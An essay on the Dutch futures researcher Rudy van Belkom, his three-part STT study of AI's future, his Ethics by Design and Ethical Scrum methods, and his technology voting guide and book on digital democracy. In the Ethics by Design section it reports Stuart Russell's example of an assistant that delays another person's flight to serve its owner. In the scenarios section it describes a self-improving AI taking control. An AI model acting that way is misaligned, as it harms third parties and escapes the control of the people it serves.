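# The career and work of Rudy van Belkom, Dutch futures researcher and director of STT

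## Education, teaching and the move to futures studies

Rudy van Belkom is a Dutch futures researcher and the director of the Netherlands Study Centre for Technology Trends (Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek, or STT). The foundation, based in The Hague, studies how technology and society may develop together. Van Belkom has written a three-part study of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) and a book on digital democracy. He also developed an online voting guide that compares voters' and parties' positions on digital technology.

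### From brand management to Fontys

Van Belkom briefly describes his early career in *AI no longer has a plug*, the 2020 book that closes the AI study. He took a master's degree in Brand, Design & Reputation Management at the European Institute for Brand Management (EURIB), and did not train in engineering or computer science. His thesis asked which factors decide whether people accept radical technological innovations, and he found that trust in the technology plays a crucial role. He gives neither the title nor the method of the thesis, so it is hard to tell whether this finding is based on a large survey or a handful of interviews.

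Van Belkom returned to the subject in *De computer zegt nee* ("Computer says no"), the second part of the AI study. He counts acceptance among the forces that will shape the use of AI, and defines it as the extent to which most groups in society are willing to leave decisions to the technology. He expects trust, and acceptance with it, to rise once the technology has proved itself and has had the effects people wanted. In the 2020 book, however, he cites 2014 research from the University of Pennsylvania in which people who saw an algorithm make a small mistake were likely to lose all trust in it, a reaction that researchers call algorithm aversion. Trust may therefore grow only slowly with good performance, and one visible error can undo it.

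Van Belkom taught in higher education for years after his studies, or perhaps partly during them. He taught concept development, which means turning an idea about what people will want into a product or service, and trend research, which means looking for early signs of change in how people live and buy. Trend research probably explains how he moved into futures studies after training in brands, since marketers and futures researchers both practise it, though usually with different time horizons.

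He also studied the role of science fiction in futures research at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, in its research group for Futures Research & Trendwatching. This was apparently not his only subject there, since the earliest version of his author note, in *Duikboten zwemmen niet* (2019, "Submarines don't swim"), says that he studied science fiction "among other things". The English note of 2020 omits those words. He names no publication from the Fontys years and reports no results, but his later books show how he handles science fiction. Each of the five scenarios in *De computer zegt nee* opens with a fictional news article from the future, so that the reader meets a changed world as an everyday event before the analysis begins. He is also wary of how films have influenced the debate. He remarks that extremes such as the end of all work or the slavery of mankind do better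 in cinemas and headlines than other visions of the future, and he traces the story of the rebellious robot back almost a hundred years, to Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* of 1927.

Van Belkom gives no dates for any of this. His notes from 2019 and 2020 also omit his earlier employers and his personal reasons for turning to futures studies or AI. He does explain the reason for the study. In his view, AI is becoming more autonomous than other technologies, so people are handing over more of their decisions, and it was time to ask where that would lead.

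Van Belkom must have joined STT by the first half of 2019, and probably by that January. Computable, a Dutch IT trade magazine, introduced him as project leader of the AI study, which was planned to last a year and a half, and reported that he carried out its first part between January and June 2019. By his own account, he did the Fontys research until he joined STT.

Patrick van der Duin also moved from Fontys to STT. He took his doctorate at Delft University of Technology on futures studies and innovation processes, led the Fontys group from 2013 to 2017 and then became director of STT, according to the author biographies in *Met de kennis van morgen* ("With tomorrow's knowledge"; van der Duin and Snijders, 2018). He was STT's director when van Belkom began the AI study, and sat on its think tank. It is not clear from either man's biography whether van der Duin brought van Belkom to STT.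 Because van Belkom's years at Fontys are undated, it is also uncertain whether the two worked there at the same time.

### The foundation he joined

The Royal Netherlands Society of Engineers (KIVI) founded STT on 29 February 1968, according to the foundation's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). According to a library abstract of a publication called *Toekomstbeeld der techniek*, research into the future of science and technology was becoming more important, and the engineers wanted a body "to study the problems of modern future-research". This wording suggests that they were interested in how to study the future as well as in future technology.

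The Netherlands already had something of a tradition in futures studies. Van der Duin and Snijders connect its growth with the reconstruction after the Second World War, when there was a strong belief that a government could build a society to plan. A national spatial planning service dated from 1941. The Central Planning Bureau, which advises the government on the economy, followed in 1945 under the economist Jan Tinbergen, and the Scientific Council for Government Policy in 1972. These are all state bodies, whereas STT is a private foundation funded by contributions from the government and from member companies, research institutes and civil society groups.

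When van Belkom arrived, some sixty senior people from those circles formed STT's General Board. They helped choose subjects, took part in studies and acted as a think tank. STT calls itself independent, although its funders also help decide what it studies and supply many of the experts it consults. This arrangement probably keeps it from depending on any single client, but STT is not an outsider to Dutch government and business and does not claim to be.

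A typical study has one project leader, who combines desk research with interviews and workshops. In the years before van Belkom's first book, the subjects included big data, an emissions-free energy system and the future of learning. The outcome is usually a book, though STT also lists articles, documentaries and "serious games", which are made to teach or to start a discussion.

STT's stated horizon is ten years and beyond on its English website and twenty years and more in its annual report for 2025. Van Belkom wrote of twenty years in 2019 and about thirty in 2020. The differences matter little because a long horizon, as van Belkom explains, is meant to free people from the assumptions of their own time, not to produce statements about a particular year. Van der Duin and Snijders make the same case for policymakers. They argue that small, careful steps feel safe when the future is unclear,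 and do lower the risk of stumbling, but can still lead to the edge of a ravine.

### Forecasting, scenarios and backcasting

In the AI study, van Belkom used three methods for looking far ahead, one after another. An invented example may help to tell them apart, in which a town has to plan its bus service when driverless buses may be coming.

*Technology forecasting* means estimating the most realistic path of a technology. Van Belkom does this using published literature and interviews with experts. The town would collect the results of trials elsewhere and ask engineers, insurers and bus companies what still goes wrong and how fast the faults are disappearing. Suppose the answers suggest that small driverless buses will run on fixed routes within ten years, but will still need a human driver in snow and on market days. The town could use this single path to decide against a thirty-year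 contract for ordinary buses, but it would not yet know whether anyone would ride the driverless ones.

In *scenario planning* the town works out several different futures, to see what each would demand of it. It might pick two things that matter a great deal and that nobody can settle in advance, namely whether the buses will cope with all conditions and whether passengers will trust them. Combining the two gives four futures:

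| | Passengers trust the buses | Passengers do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The buses cope with all conditions** | Buses run all night, and the drivers need other work | Buses run half empty unless the town pays for staff on board |
| **They do not** | Residents demand a service that the town cannot deliver | Ordinary buses stay, and the town must keep finding drivers |

The planners look for decisions that would be sensible in most of the four scenarios, such as training drivers to work as attendants, and for decisions that would be ruinous in one. They don't have to predict which scenario will come about, but they note which early signs would show that the town is heading for one rather than the others. Van Belkom developed his own scenarios in creative workshops with experts from different fields, and he also attached early warning signals to each.

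*Backcasting* starts with a desired future and reasons backwards. The town might decide that in 2050 every resident, including those who cannot drive, should be able to reach the hospital within half an hour at any time of day or night. A night service to the outlying villages would then have to be running by 2040. For that, the contract that starts in 2035 must oblige the bus company to serve those villages, so the council has to settle before then what it will pay for routes that lose money. Driverless buses become one possible means to this goal, and may turn out to be the cheapest or play no part at all.

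The difficult step in backcasting is the first one, choosing a desired future, because that choice depends on values and research cannot settle it. A town can at least ask its residents which future they want, but Van Belkom asked experts, administrators and students, who are not representative of the people who will have to live with AI.

He called the three stages predicting, exploring and normative. The predicting stage covers forecasts up to ten years ahead, the exploring stage covers scenarios ten to twenty years ahead, and the normative stage covers a desired future twenty to thirty years ahead. This order makes sense because existing machines, laws and habits limit what can happen in the next few years, which provides a basis for estimates. Further out, less is fixed and there is more room for choice.

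### Why futures researchers say they do not predict

STT states in its annual report that it describes alternative futures and does not make predictions. Van der Duin explained the reasoning in his foreword to van Belkom's *De computer zegt nee*. He argues that too many past predictions have failed for anyone to defend the claim that we can know the future. AI has revived the hope of predicting it, since more data and better calculation should give better forecasts. But AI also relies on historical data, which, however plentiful, describes a time when the world was different.

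His example is the Dutch tax authority, which has enough data to know what people owe this year and to estimate next year's sum very accurately, but cannot say what it will be taxing in 2030. Similarly, the town can estimate next year's income from tickets quite well, but it cannot tell from its records whether there will still be tickets in 2050.

Taken literally, the slogan claims too much. Van Belkom himself labelled the first part of his study technology forecasting, which is a form of prediction. Van der Duin and Snijders also recall that in 1984 population forecasts pointed to a doubling of the number of elderly people by 2020, which put ageing on the Dutch political agenda. Demographers had an advantage because the pensioners of 2020 were already alive in 1984 and could be counted. Researchers can make forecasts when the future depends mainly on things already in place, as it did here.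 The slogan holds up better for futures that depend on inventions, politics or changes of mind, where researchers do better to prepare for several outcomes.

Shell is the field's favourite proof that such preparation works. According to van der Duin, it was the only oil company in the 1970s to allow for a rise in the oil price caused by political tension in the Middle East, and its success made scenarios popular. This is a single case told by futures researchers themselves, and the many scenario exercises that changed nothing are not well known.

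A set of scenarios is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction, which is a real weakness, because one of the scenarios usually comes near the truth. Their value therefore has to show in the decisions people make with them. Van der Duin and Snijders list several such uses, including raising awareness, putting a question on the agenda and testing whether an existing policy would still work in different circumstances. They report that most futures research at Dutch ministries serves to inspire policy discussions, which is about the hardest effect to measure. They also concede that there is little research on how futures studies and policymaking connect.

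Van Belkom declines to predict the future less because knowledge is limited than because people have agency. He says that people wrongly treat the future as something that happens to them. In the first part of the AI study he wrote that we steer the future ourselves, and in the second part that we can steer it. The annual report he signed in March 2026 says only that we can partly shape it together. The claim has grown more modest over the years, and more plausible, but his conclusion has stayed the same. The OECD's *Rudy van Belkom*, a speaker biography for one of its events, and The Next Speaker's *Rudy van Belkom*, an agency profile offering his lectures, both state in nearly identical words that the question is which future we want, and no longer which one we will get.

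## The study of the future of AI, to 2020

Van Belkom's study of AI fills three books, which STT published in 2019 and 2020 under the single number 92. In them, he asks how AI will affect decision-making in the future. Van Belkom points out that people base decisions on their picture of a situation and their ambitions as well as on facts, and that they disagree about what counts as a hard fact. An automated system might add some objectivity, so he asks how much of the process it could take over and how much people would want to hand over.

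| Book | Method | Looks ahead | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Duikboten zwemmen niet* | Technology forecasting | 0–10 years | 40 experts, from AI specialists to psychologists |
| *De computer zegt nee* | Scenario planning | 10–20 years | 30 experts in four workshops |
| *AI no longer has a plug* | Backcasting | 20–30 years | Over 100 experts, administrators and students, through an online questionnaire |

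Van Belkom changed his plan along the way. In the first book he still meant to look only five, ten and twenty years ahead, and to end with a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. He replaced the Delphi study with an ordinary questionnaire, which could record what people wanted but didn't require them to defend their answers to anyone else.

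A think tank of twelve advised on all three parts. Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, then at the publisher Elsevier, chaired it, and the members came from ministries, universities, the research institute TNO and companies such as Capgemini and T-Mobile. Several of them were also consulted as experts and wrote guest essays for the books. The study therefore draws on a fairly small Dutch circle, and most of the people who criticise van Belkom in it had also helped him make it.

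### A forecast without agreement

The title of the first book reflects an argument van Belkom made to Computable. Submarines don't swim like fish and aircraft don't fly like birds, he said, so computers needn't think like people. He still thought it conceivable that someone would crack "the intelligence code". Machines had already beaten people at physical labour and calculation, and he expected that a machine that rivalled their intellect would be the next insult to humanity.

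Van Belkom describes AI as the outcome of several technologies working together, and names three that might produce it. Whole brain emulation would scan a brain and run the copy on a computer. Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands, for instance to move an artificial limb. The study focuses mainly on the third, machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data.

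In the second book, van Belkom recalls that some experts thought AI with the full range of human abilities was imminent, while others expected it to take almost 200 years. This forecast is so wide that hardly any outcome could refute it, and it is difficult to call it the most realistic path of a technology. The forty participants were also selected, and some were psychologists and management experts, so their answers are not a poll of the field. The estimate of almost 200 years now looks too long, because by late 2026 AI systems were proving new mathematical theorems and finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

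### Five futures with AI

The driverless bus example crossed two uncertainties. Van Belkom thought two were too few for AI and used four "drivers": acceptance; the strategic advantage that governments and companies see in AI; the availability of resources such as data, computing power and knowledge; and how well the technology performs compared with people. He pictures the drivers as sliders on a mixing desk, and different settings lead to five scenarios.

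| Scenario | Strategic interest | Resources | Performance | Acceptance | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Over | Given up | Low | Disappointing | Collapses | Almost none |
| The winner takes all | Very high | Limited | Limited | Low | A tool that extends human intelligence |
| Privacy for sale | Very high | High | Beats people at specialist tasks only | Very high | A substitute for people |
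| Robot Rights | High | Very high | On a par with people | Fairly limited | A partner with legal rights |
| The Singularity is here | High | Very high | Beyond people in every field | Very high | In control |

All five fictional news articles are dated 16 December 2035. In *Game Over*, fatal accidents and biased systems have destroyed trust, investors have left, and laws forbid fully automated decisions. Doctors have gone back to reading every lung scan themselves, and human error in traffic still kills thousands of people a day. Van Belkom clearly regards this as a loss. He writes that people blamed the machines for prejudices that came from their own data, and so never dealt with those prejudices.

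In *The winner takes all*, governments race for the lead and keep people in charge because they fear foreign interference. Everyone has a virtual assistant, at least in theory, and society divides into "cans", who can still make their own choices, and "cannots", who do whatever the system recommends. This scenario comes closest of the five to the general-purpose chatbots that arrived a few years later.

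*Privacy for sale* has the most carefully developed mechanism. Insurers charge less to customers who share their data, so poorer people share it and live more healthily to keep their premiums down. Rich people pay extra for privacy and can keep their unhealthy habits. Specialised systems that nobody would call intelligent on their own are linked until they run whole cities, and minorities about whom there is little data are overlooked.

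In *Robot Rights*, the Dutch Supreme Court makes intelligent machines legal persons to settle who pays when a self-learning machine causes damage. The machines can then be sued, but they can also sue, and van Belkom wonders how one would punish a chip. In *The Singularity is here*, a system has repeatedly improved itself until humans can no longer understand it. Crime and inequality are lower than ever, yet people pay to have the chips under their skin removed, and lose their civil rights when they do.

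Van Belkom used the scenarios to criticise the Dutch government's AI action plan of October 2019. He thought the government's drive to automate was steering the country towards *Privacy for sale*, while its wish to be a front runner fitted *The winner takes all*. In his view, the cabinet had planned for one dominant future and should have allowed for others.

The early warning signals are weaker. For each scenario he lists three headlines, such as a *Financial Times* warning from 2018 that an AI winter was coming. The headlines show that people were already discussing the idea, but he gives no threshold, such as a fall in investment, for deciding that the scenario is approaching. As director he returned to the problem and proposed an Early Warning Team.

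Van Belkom calls the chance of utopia or dystopia relatively small in the Dutch text of 2019, and he calls both very unlikely in the English text of 2020. Yet he justifies the whole third part by saying that AI could become the first technology to determine its own future. The two claims are compatible if he means a remote possibility with enormous consequences, and he does say that the possible impact makes the extremes worth thinking about. But the possibility has become less remote. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, although people still decided what to build. He later proposed a method that needs such people, because it starts with a team that sets the requirements.

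### Why guidelines were not enough

By 2020 there were many sets of ethical principles for AI. Van Belkom cites researchers at ETH Zurich who had compared 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and fairness in 68, but the recommendations on each differed greatly. Some guidelines required only that the decision-making process be explainable, while others required every decision to be fully traceable.

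His main objection is that principles conflict as soon as someone builds an AI system. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can be very accurate, but nobody can trace exactly how it reaches a result. Linear regression is easy to explain but much less flexible. A lender that removes postcodes from its model to avoid disadvantaging an ethnic group may also lose real information about job security. The model then makes more mistakes, which in other applications can compromise safety.

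Even two definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a court uses software to estimate who will reoffend, and the records show 40 reoffenders per hundred people in one group and 20 per hundred in another. If the software gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded risk, it will label a larger share of the first group dangerous. To label equal shares of both groups dangerous, it would have to treat people with the same recorded risk differently. A guideline that requires fairness doesn't specify which approach the programmer should use, and the records may reflect biased policing, which makes the choice harder.

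The European Commission's expert group had said that its seven requirements for trustworthy AI were equally important. Van Belkom tested this by asking 108 people to rank seven aims by priority.

| Aim | Average score |
|---|---|
| People staying in control | 4.81 |
| Protecting personal data | 4.80 |
| Fighting inequality | 4.67 |
| Optimising human choices | 3.88 |
| Making systems explainable | 3.77 |
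| Settling accountability | 3.34 |
| Improving the country's international position | 2.73 |

The ranking shows that respondents valued some things more than others, but it tests the European list only loosely because it replaces technical safety and the well-being of society with efficiency and international position. The top three are also too close together to put in order. The differences between groups are more interesting. AI experts were more willing than the others to let systems decide autonomously and to accept uncertainty. Administrators would risk international tension for a national lead in AI, and students worried more about privacy.

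Van Belkom does not report how many respondents belonged to each group or how he recruited them, so the differences between the groups are only impressions. The questionnaire is also a weak basis for backcasting, because it produced a list of priorities held in 2020 rather than a picture of a desirable society in 2050.

He also criticises the checklists and impact assessments that already existed, because an organisation can tick every item without really meeting it, since nobody knows what 70% transparency would mean. These tools help people judge a system from outside but give developers little help in building one that behaves well. He suspects that this suits some companies, and recalls that Google dissolved its external ethics council a week after announcing it.

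### Ethics by Design

Ethics by Design is supposed to close this gap by building ethical requirements into the system. Van Belkom distinguishes three ways of doing so.

In *static learning*, programmers write the rules in advance. People can read and debate them, and tell fairly easily when a system breaks them. But nobody can foresee every exception. For example, a car must not run a red light, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a group of people.

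In *adaptive learning*, the system works out what people value by observing their behaviour. Van Belkom takes this approach from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to start out uncertain about human values. It handles exceptions better, but people give up much of their control, and the machine has to weigh one person's wishes against everyone else's. In one of Russell's examples, an assistant discovers its owner has forgotten a spouse's birthday and has a meeting that evening. It solves the problem by delaying the flight of the person the owner is due to meet.

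In *intuitive learning*, van Belkom's own preference, people decide how much each goal should weigh and the system calculates which action scores best. An invented case shows the arithmetic. A car can drive past a school, which scores 9 for speed and 5 for safety, or take the ring road, which scores 6 and 8. If society gives speed a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, the totals are:

- School route: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2
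- Ring road: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

The car takes the ring road. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the school route would score higher, at 7.4 to 6.8. Choosing the weights is therefore the moral decision, and van Belkom wants society to make it.

Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, had argued that this cannot work in general. Once the calculation includes freedom or well-being, there may be no formula for a good outcome that avoids violating people's moral intuitions. Van Belkom reports the objection but does not answer it, saying only that intuitive learning nevertheless seems the only way to cope with the complexity of ethics.

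He admitted that the technology was not ready, and put his hope in hybrid systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. The developers of today's chatbots mostly train models on people's judgements of their answers instead, and sometimes on written principles too. This mixes rules with learning, as he recommended, but parliaments do not set the weights, and nobody can simply look them up in the finished model.

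### The Ethical Scrum

Even good requirements can go wrong during development, because each technical choice may raise a new problem. Van Belkom therefore distrusts methods that fix all values at the start. In Scrum, a common way of developing software, teams work in short rounds and can change their plans after each one. The Ethical Scrum adds moral questions to those rounds. Van Belkom applies it to the example of a collision between two self-driving cars.

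The team begins with a value, such as transparency, and translates it for everyone with a stake in the crash. It borrows the "user story" format to do this: "As [stakeholder], I want [value] in order to serve [interest], given [context]." The team then does the same for privacy.

| Stakeholder | What transparency should provide | What privacy should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A trace of the error, to avoid further collisions | Data that stay intact and accurate |
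| User | Information about what the car is doing and what comes next | Protection of personal information |
| Legislator | Explanations on which to base stricter requirements | Protocols for access to the data |
| Insurer | An explanation that shows who was at fault | Clarity about who may see which data, and when |

Turning one vague value into several concrete wishes makes the conflicts easier to see. The manufacturer, for example, wants to trace everything the car recorded, which may include where the user had been.

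Next, the participants weigh the wishes. Scrum teams often do this with number cards, but van Belkom prefers clothing sizes, from S to XL. With numbers, it would seem that one interest is exactly a hundred times as important as another, or that a good deed can make up for a bad one. Finally, the team looks for a design that serves the most important wishes together. For instance, the car might keep only the data from the last minute before a crash, encrypt it, and release it under a legal protocol. If testing shows that a minute is too short to find the error, the team reopens the question in the next round.

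The method is useful mainly because it makes people say whose transparency they mean. However, it has no rule for deciding who takes part, and the example leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who have the most to lose from a badly designed car. The clothing sizes also fit poorly with intuitive learning. A system that calculates the best action needs numbers, so somebody must decide how much more an XL counts than an M. Van Belkom himself says that existing design methods lack a step for quantifying good and bad, and his own method comes close to providing one but does not.

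He also turned the approach into a game, Ethics Inc., with the AI standards committee of NEN, the Dutch standards institute, and the AI research group of HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht. Players take the perspectives of different stakeholders and weigh their interests against each other to turn a general discussion about ethics into design choices. Future Based's short profile, *Inverse Surveillance x Rudy van Belkom*, describes it as a design game inspired by scrum. The book introduced the game, so it could not report results, and it is unclear whether any development team has used the game on a real system.

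### Who should carry the responsibility

The guest authors in van Belkom's third book have less faith than he does in designs that reconcile values. Maarten Stol of the AI company BrainCreators argues that machine learning is statistical and will never be completely correct. When developers make systems more complex to get closer to perfection, the systems become harder to explain. In his view, existing technology can never fully escape this trade-off, and some guidelines will have to give way.

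Marijn Janssen, a professor at Delft University of Technology, considers complete transparency an illusion for most people. He wants testing before use, as with medicines, and governance based on an understanding of organisations as well as technology. Bernard ter Haar, an adviser at the Dutch interior ministry, finds all the theory somewhat paralysing. Societies turn their morals into law every day, he writes, but legislators hesitate over digital matters because they lack knowledge.

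Van Belkom's conclusion grew out of the "appathon" of April 2020, at which the Dutch health ministry had developers hastily improve coronavirus tracing apps. None of the apps met the privacy guidelines, and critics called the result ethically irresponsible. Van Belkom thought the critics were blaming the wrong thing. A tracing app has to trade off missed infections against healthy people sent into quarantine. Nobody had told the programmers how many errors of each kind were acceptable, so they had to decide for themselves.

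He therefore wants legislators to listen to society and define the goals, and programmers to be responsible only for pursuing them well. If that is impossible, he adds, perhaps people should not want to use AI at all. This division of labour is attractive, but it depends on the legislators whom ter Haar describes as hesitant and lacking knowledge.

When van Belkom wrote this, the European Commission had just proposed that risky AI systems pass an assessment before they reach the market. He welcomed binding rules but thought they would still give developers too few tools. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addressed his concern. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The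 provider therefore has duties during design as well as tests afterwards, and these fall on the company rather than the individual programmer.

The Act does not set the weights, though. It requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which are the kind of work NEN does. It also relies on human supervision, whereas van Belkom hoped for machines that could make moral judgements themselves. His own example falls largely outside the Act's requirements, because separate European rules on vehicle approval cover cars.

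## The voting guide on technology and the book on digital democracy

Van Belkom ended his study of AI by asking legislators to listen to society and then set the goals for technology. Voters can only judge how well politicians do this if they know what each party wants, and he thought they had little chance of finding out before the Dutch parliamentary election of 17 March 2021. So he developed an online voting guide on digital technology for STT, the Technologie Kieswijzer, and launched it a month before the vote.

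Van Belkom was interested in elections before he joined STT. In *Alive and Clicking* (2022), his book on digital democracy, he recalls that voting guides never showed more than a 60% match with any party, so he felt he was wasting the other 40% of his vote. In 2015 he began work on Het Nieuwe Kiezen ("The New Vote"), a proposal to let people vote on each subject separately instead of for one party. It grew into a platform for democratic tools, and STT made the technology voting guide in collaboration with Het Nieuwe Kiezen, according to the press release *Lancering Technologie Kieswijzer* (STT, 2021).

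### A gap in the campaign

In *De Technologie Kieswijzer 2021* (2021), his analysis of the results, Van Belkom gives two reasons for the guide. None of the 30 statements that year in StemWijzer, the most widely used Dutch voting guide, concerned technology. The party programmes mentioned terms such as disinformation and facial recognition, but most parties had no concrete plans. He found this hard to accept after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly marked people as fraudsters, partly because of their nationality. He writes that politicians mostly debated the administrative errors and largely ignored the algorithm that had helped select the victims.

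His complaint about the programmes is weaker than the one about StemWijzer. Hofmans (2021), in *Technologie in de verkiezingen 2021*, reviewed them all for the technology site Tweakers and found several passages on technology in each, and sometimes whole chapters. The Leiden legal scholar Anne Meuwese (2021) examined only what the parties wrote about algorithmic decisions. The parties clearly did write about technology, but many may have avoided choosing between solutions, and van Belkom designed the guide to make them choose.

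### Five answers instead of agree or disagree

Van Belkom selected 17 subjects from party programmes, research reports, letters to parliament and news articles, and wrote five possible solutions for each. A steering group of STT board members and a think tank of outside experts checked the content. He showed it to the parties only after that, and each picked the solutions it stood for and explained why. Eighteen parties took part, while BIJ1, a small left-wing party, and Geert Wilders's PVV declined. Because the parties had no say in the questions, some solutions had no party's support.

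Van Belkom deliberately avoided agree-or-disagree statements. Almost everyone agrees that the government should protect online privacy, so the answer reveals little. He instead asked how it should do so, for instance by banning the trade in personal data, enforcing existing law or letting citizens manage their own data. He had also noticed that parties in other guides often tick "agree" and then argue the opposite in their explanation.

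Users chose one solution per question and could mark the subjects they found most important, which then weighed more heavily in the advice. If, for illustration, marked subjects counted double and a user marked three, a party that shared eight of the user's answers, including those three, would score 11. It would rank above a party that shared ten answers but none of the marked ones, which would score 10.

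The format allows only one choice, so a party that wants both a minister for digital affairs and stronger supervisors has to pick one. A user who picks the other gets no match, although the user and the party may agree on everything. The guide therefore shows priorities better than agreement, which Van Belkom accepts because he wanted to know where the political focus should lie.

One question was how technology could best serve the future of democracy:

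| Technology should be used so that... | Users | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| politicians weigh the input of experts and scientists | 52% | 0 |
| it has no great impact on how democracy is organised | 15% | 8 |
| citizens can vote on an issue or leave it to a representative | 14% | No count given |
| citizens can represent themselves and directly influence state affairs | 13% | 6 |
| a diverse group of citizens, drawn by lot, can reach a decision together | 6% | No count given |

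Van Belkom treats the first row as a gap between what voters want and what parties offer. But hardly anyone opposes listening to experts, so this answer has much the same flaw as the agree-or-disagree statements he rejects. Parties may also have thought that politicians can consult scientists without new technology.

### Three elections

Van Belkom's analysis and STT's *Impactprogramma 2023* both put the number of people who used the first edition at almost 30,000, while his OECD speaker biography and Computable's report on the results put it at more than 30,000. The lower figure is safer, since STT had the data and no reason to understate its own success.

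The guide had a read-aloud function for the 2.5 million people in the Netherlands who struggle with reading and writing, but most of its users were highly educated men. Van Belkom acknowledges that their answers do not represent the country. He nevertheless argues that differences between groups of users reveal something about the Dutch as a whole, because the bias is the same in each group, but he gives no evidence that it is. The bias could differ if, for instance, young users came from a technology blog and older ones from a radio programme. His chi-squared test can show that a difference between users under 36 and older users is probably not due to chance, but not that the difference exists among people who never opened the guide.

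| Election | Users | Parties taking part | Absent parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Almost 30,000 | 18 | PVV, BIJ1 |
| November 2023 | 12,000 | 17 | Included PVV, BVNL, New Social Contract and Denk |
| October 2025 | No published figure found | No published figure found | No published list found |

The absences mattered more in 2023 because the PVV, which according to Computable did not respond, won the election. Users therefore could not compare their answers with those of the largest party in the new parliament.

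In *Technologie Kieswijzer 2023*, an article for the magazine iBestuur, van Belkom again compared the views of users and parties. Almost 40% of users wanted a minister for digital affairs, about as many as in 2021, but only five of the 17 parties did. Only three parties gave priority to digital citizenship in schools, down from nine in 2021. Users and parties were closest on demonstrations, where most wanted the authorities to use digital surveillance only to investigate offences. Van Belkom also writes that a large majority of users wanted to give experts more weight, but none of the scales on his charts goes beyond 50%, so this was probably just the largest group.

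Van Belkom presented the results at an event of ECP (2023), a Dutch platform for the information society, with a panel that included three members of parliament. Based on an interview with him, the technology news site IO+ reported that the Dutch had become more critical of technology since 2021. The users of 2023 were a different and much smaller group, so the change could reflect who filled in the guide rather than a shift in Dutch opinion.

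The third edition was online by 11 October 2025 and covered nearly the same subjects. StemWijzer now had one statement on digital matters, but van Belkom still found this coverage unacceptable. According to IO+'s *Third edition of Technology Voting Guide ready for use* (2025), he saw sharper differences between parties, especially over government control versus the market and national versus European solutions. Some conservative parties wanted to experiment freely with AI, while established progressive parties urged caution.

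STT says in its 2023 programme that the first guide led parties to formulate concrete positions. The parties did choose answers in public, but they picked them from a list supplied to them, and van Belkom said in 2025 that many of their answers in 2021 and 2023 had been fairly random and lacked a consistent vision. He attributes the sharper positions of 2025 to digitisation becoming a polarising issue, and it is unclear whether the guide contributed.

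It is equally uncertain what users learned. Van Belkom wanted to improve their media literacy, but he reports no test of what they knew before and after using the guide. The 2021 national voter study, *Versplinterde vertegenwoordiging*, found that people used voting guides eagerly in that campaign but found it relatively hard to tell the parties apart. This suggests that there was a need for sharper questions and that voting guides in general had not met it.

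### Why he sees hope for democracy

The guide was part of an eighteen-month study of the future of democracy, which van Belkom began in September 2020. He first planned a gloomy book called *Clickbait Democracy*, about platforms that sell voters' attention to the highest bidder. The guide seemed to support its argument, since 45% of users thought that fighting the mass spread of disinformation was the best defence against digital interference in elections. He changed the book's argument and title after reading the research. He had found little evidence that targeted political advertisements change votes, and several studies in which most people resisted disinformation and got their news from varied sources.

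In *Alive and Clicking*, Van Belkom says he thinks the filter bubble, in which algorithms supposedly hide other opinions from people, is largely a myth, but he considers echo chambers a real danger. People in an echo chamber can still come across other views, but they have stopped trusting anyone who holds them. A favourable review in Computable highlighted his comparison of echo chambers to a sect.

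Young people are his main source of hope. They vote less than adults, but they protest and organise online, and he blames political institutions as well as the young for the lower turnout. He also cites an American survey in which 43% of young social media users said that using social media when depressed, stressed or anxious usually made them feel better, while 17% said it made them feel worse. These are self-reports, which he treats with suspicion elsewhere. He points out that although a majority of people say their phones make them depressed, objective measures show hardly any connection.

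To hear from young people, van Belkom held an international essay contest with Teach the Future, a movement that teaches pupils to think about the future. Computable praised him for involving them. But he had to call and email people to get entries, and he had invited a network of young idealists, so the three essays he printed are not evidence that their generation is engaged. The most useful one came from Chantal Nyuykividzem, a seventeen-year-old from Cameroon, who hoped for fair elections. Van Belkom admits that her essay made him see what he had overlooked. He had been looking for ways to give people influence beyond elections and had taken it for granted that elections already work.

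He also relies on a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of technology experts. About half expected technology to weaken democracy by 2030, and a third expected it to strengthen democracy. He writes that over two-thirds foresaw significant social innovation when the question was more positive. But that was a different question, and an expert can expect technology to damage democracy and people to invent new ways of repairing it without contradiction.

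A member of his sounding board asked whether there really was hope or whether Van Belkom just wanted there to be. Van Belkom replies that optimism is the belief that things will turn out well, whereas hope is the ability to work towards a good future despite the obstacles. The distinction is sensible, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because almost no bad news would rule out hope in this sense.

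### Paris, Taiwan and the limits of participation

Van Belkom is more critical of digital participation than his subtitle, *There is hope for democracy*, suggests. In 2016 Paris let residents decide online how to spend €100 million. He calculates that this was less than €45 per resident and 5% of the city's budget, and that little more than 4% of the population voted. Most of the completed projects were cycle paths, urban gardens or neighbourhood landscaping. He also warns of a paradox in which opening more channels may make participation more unequal, because the same active citizens tend to use them.

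He therefore wants governments to make room for what people already do online, from sharing a slogan to signing petitions and campaigning. Critics call much of this "slacktivism", activism for the lazy. Van Belkom answers that thousands of small gestures can build a movement, and that people who are politically active online are also more likely to be active offline. The second point doesn't show that online activity leads to offline activity, since people who care about politics may do both.

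Taiwan is his best example. In 2014, students occupied its parliament over a trade deal with China. The government then sought help from the civic hackers who had supported the students, and one of them, Audrey Tang, became digital minister. In the vTaiwan process, people propose a problem, give their opinions online, watch stakeholders discuss them in live broadcasts and help work out a solution. Parliament still decides on any new law.

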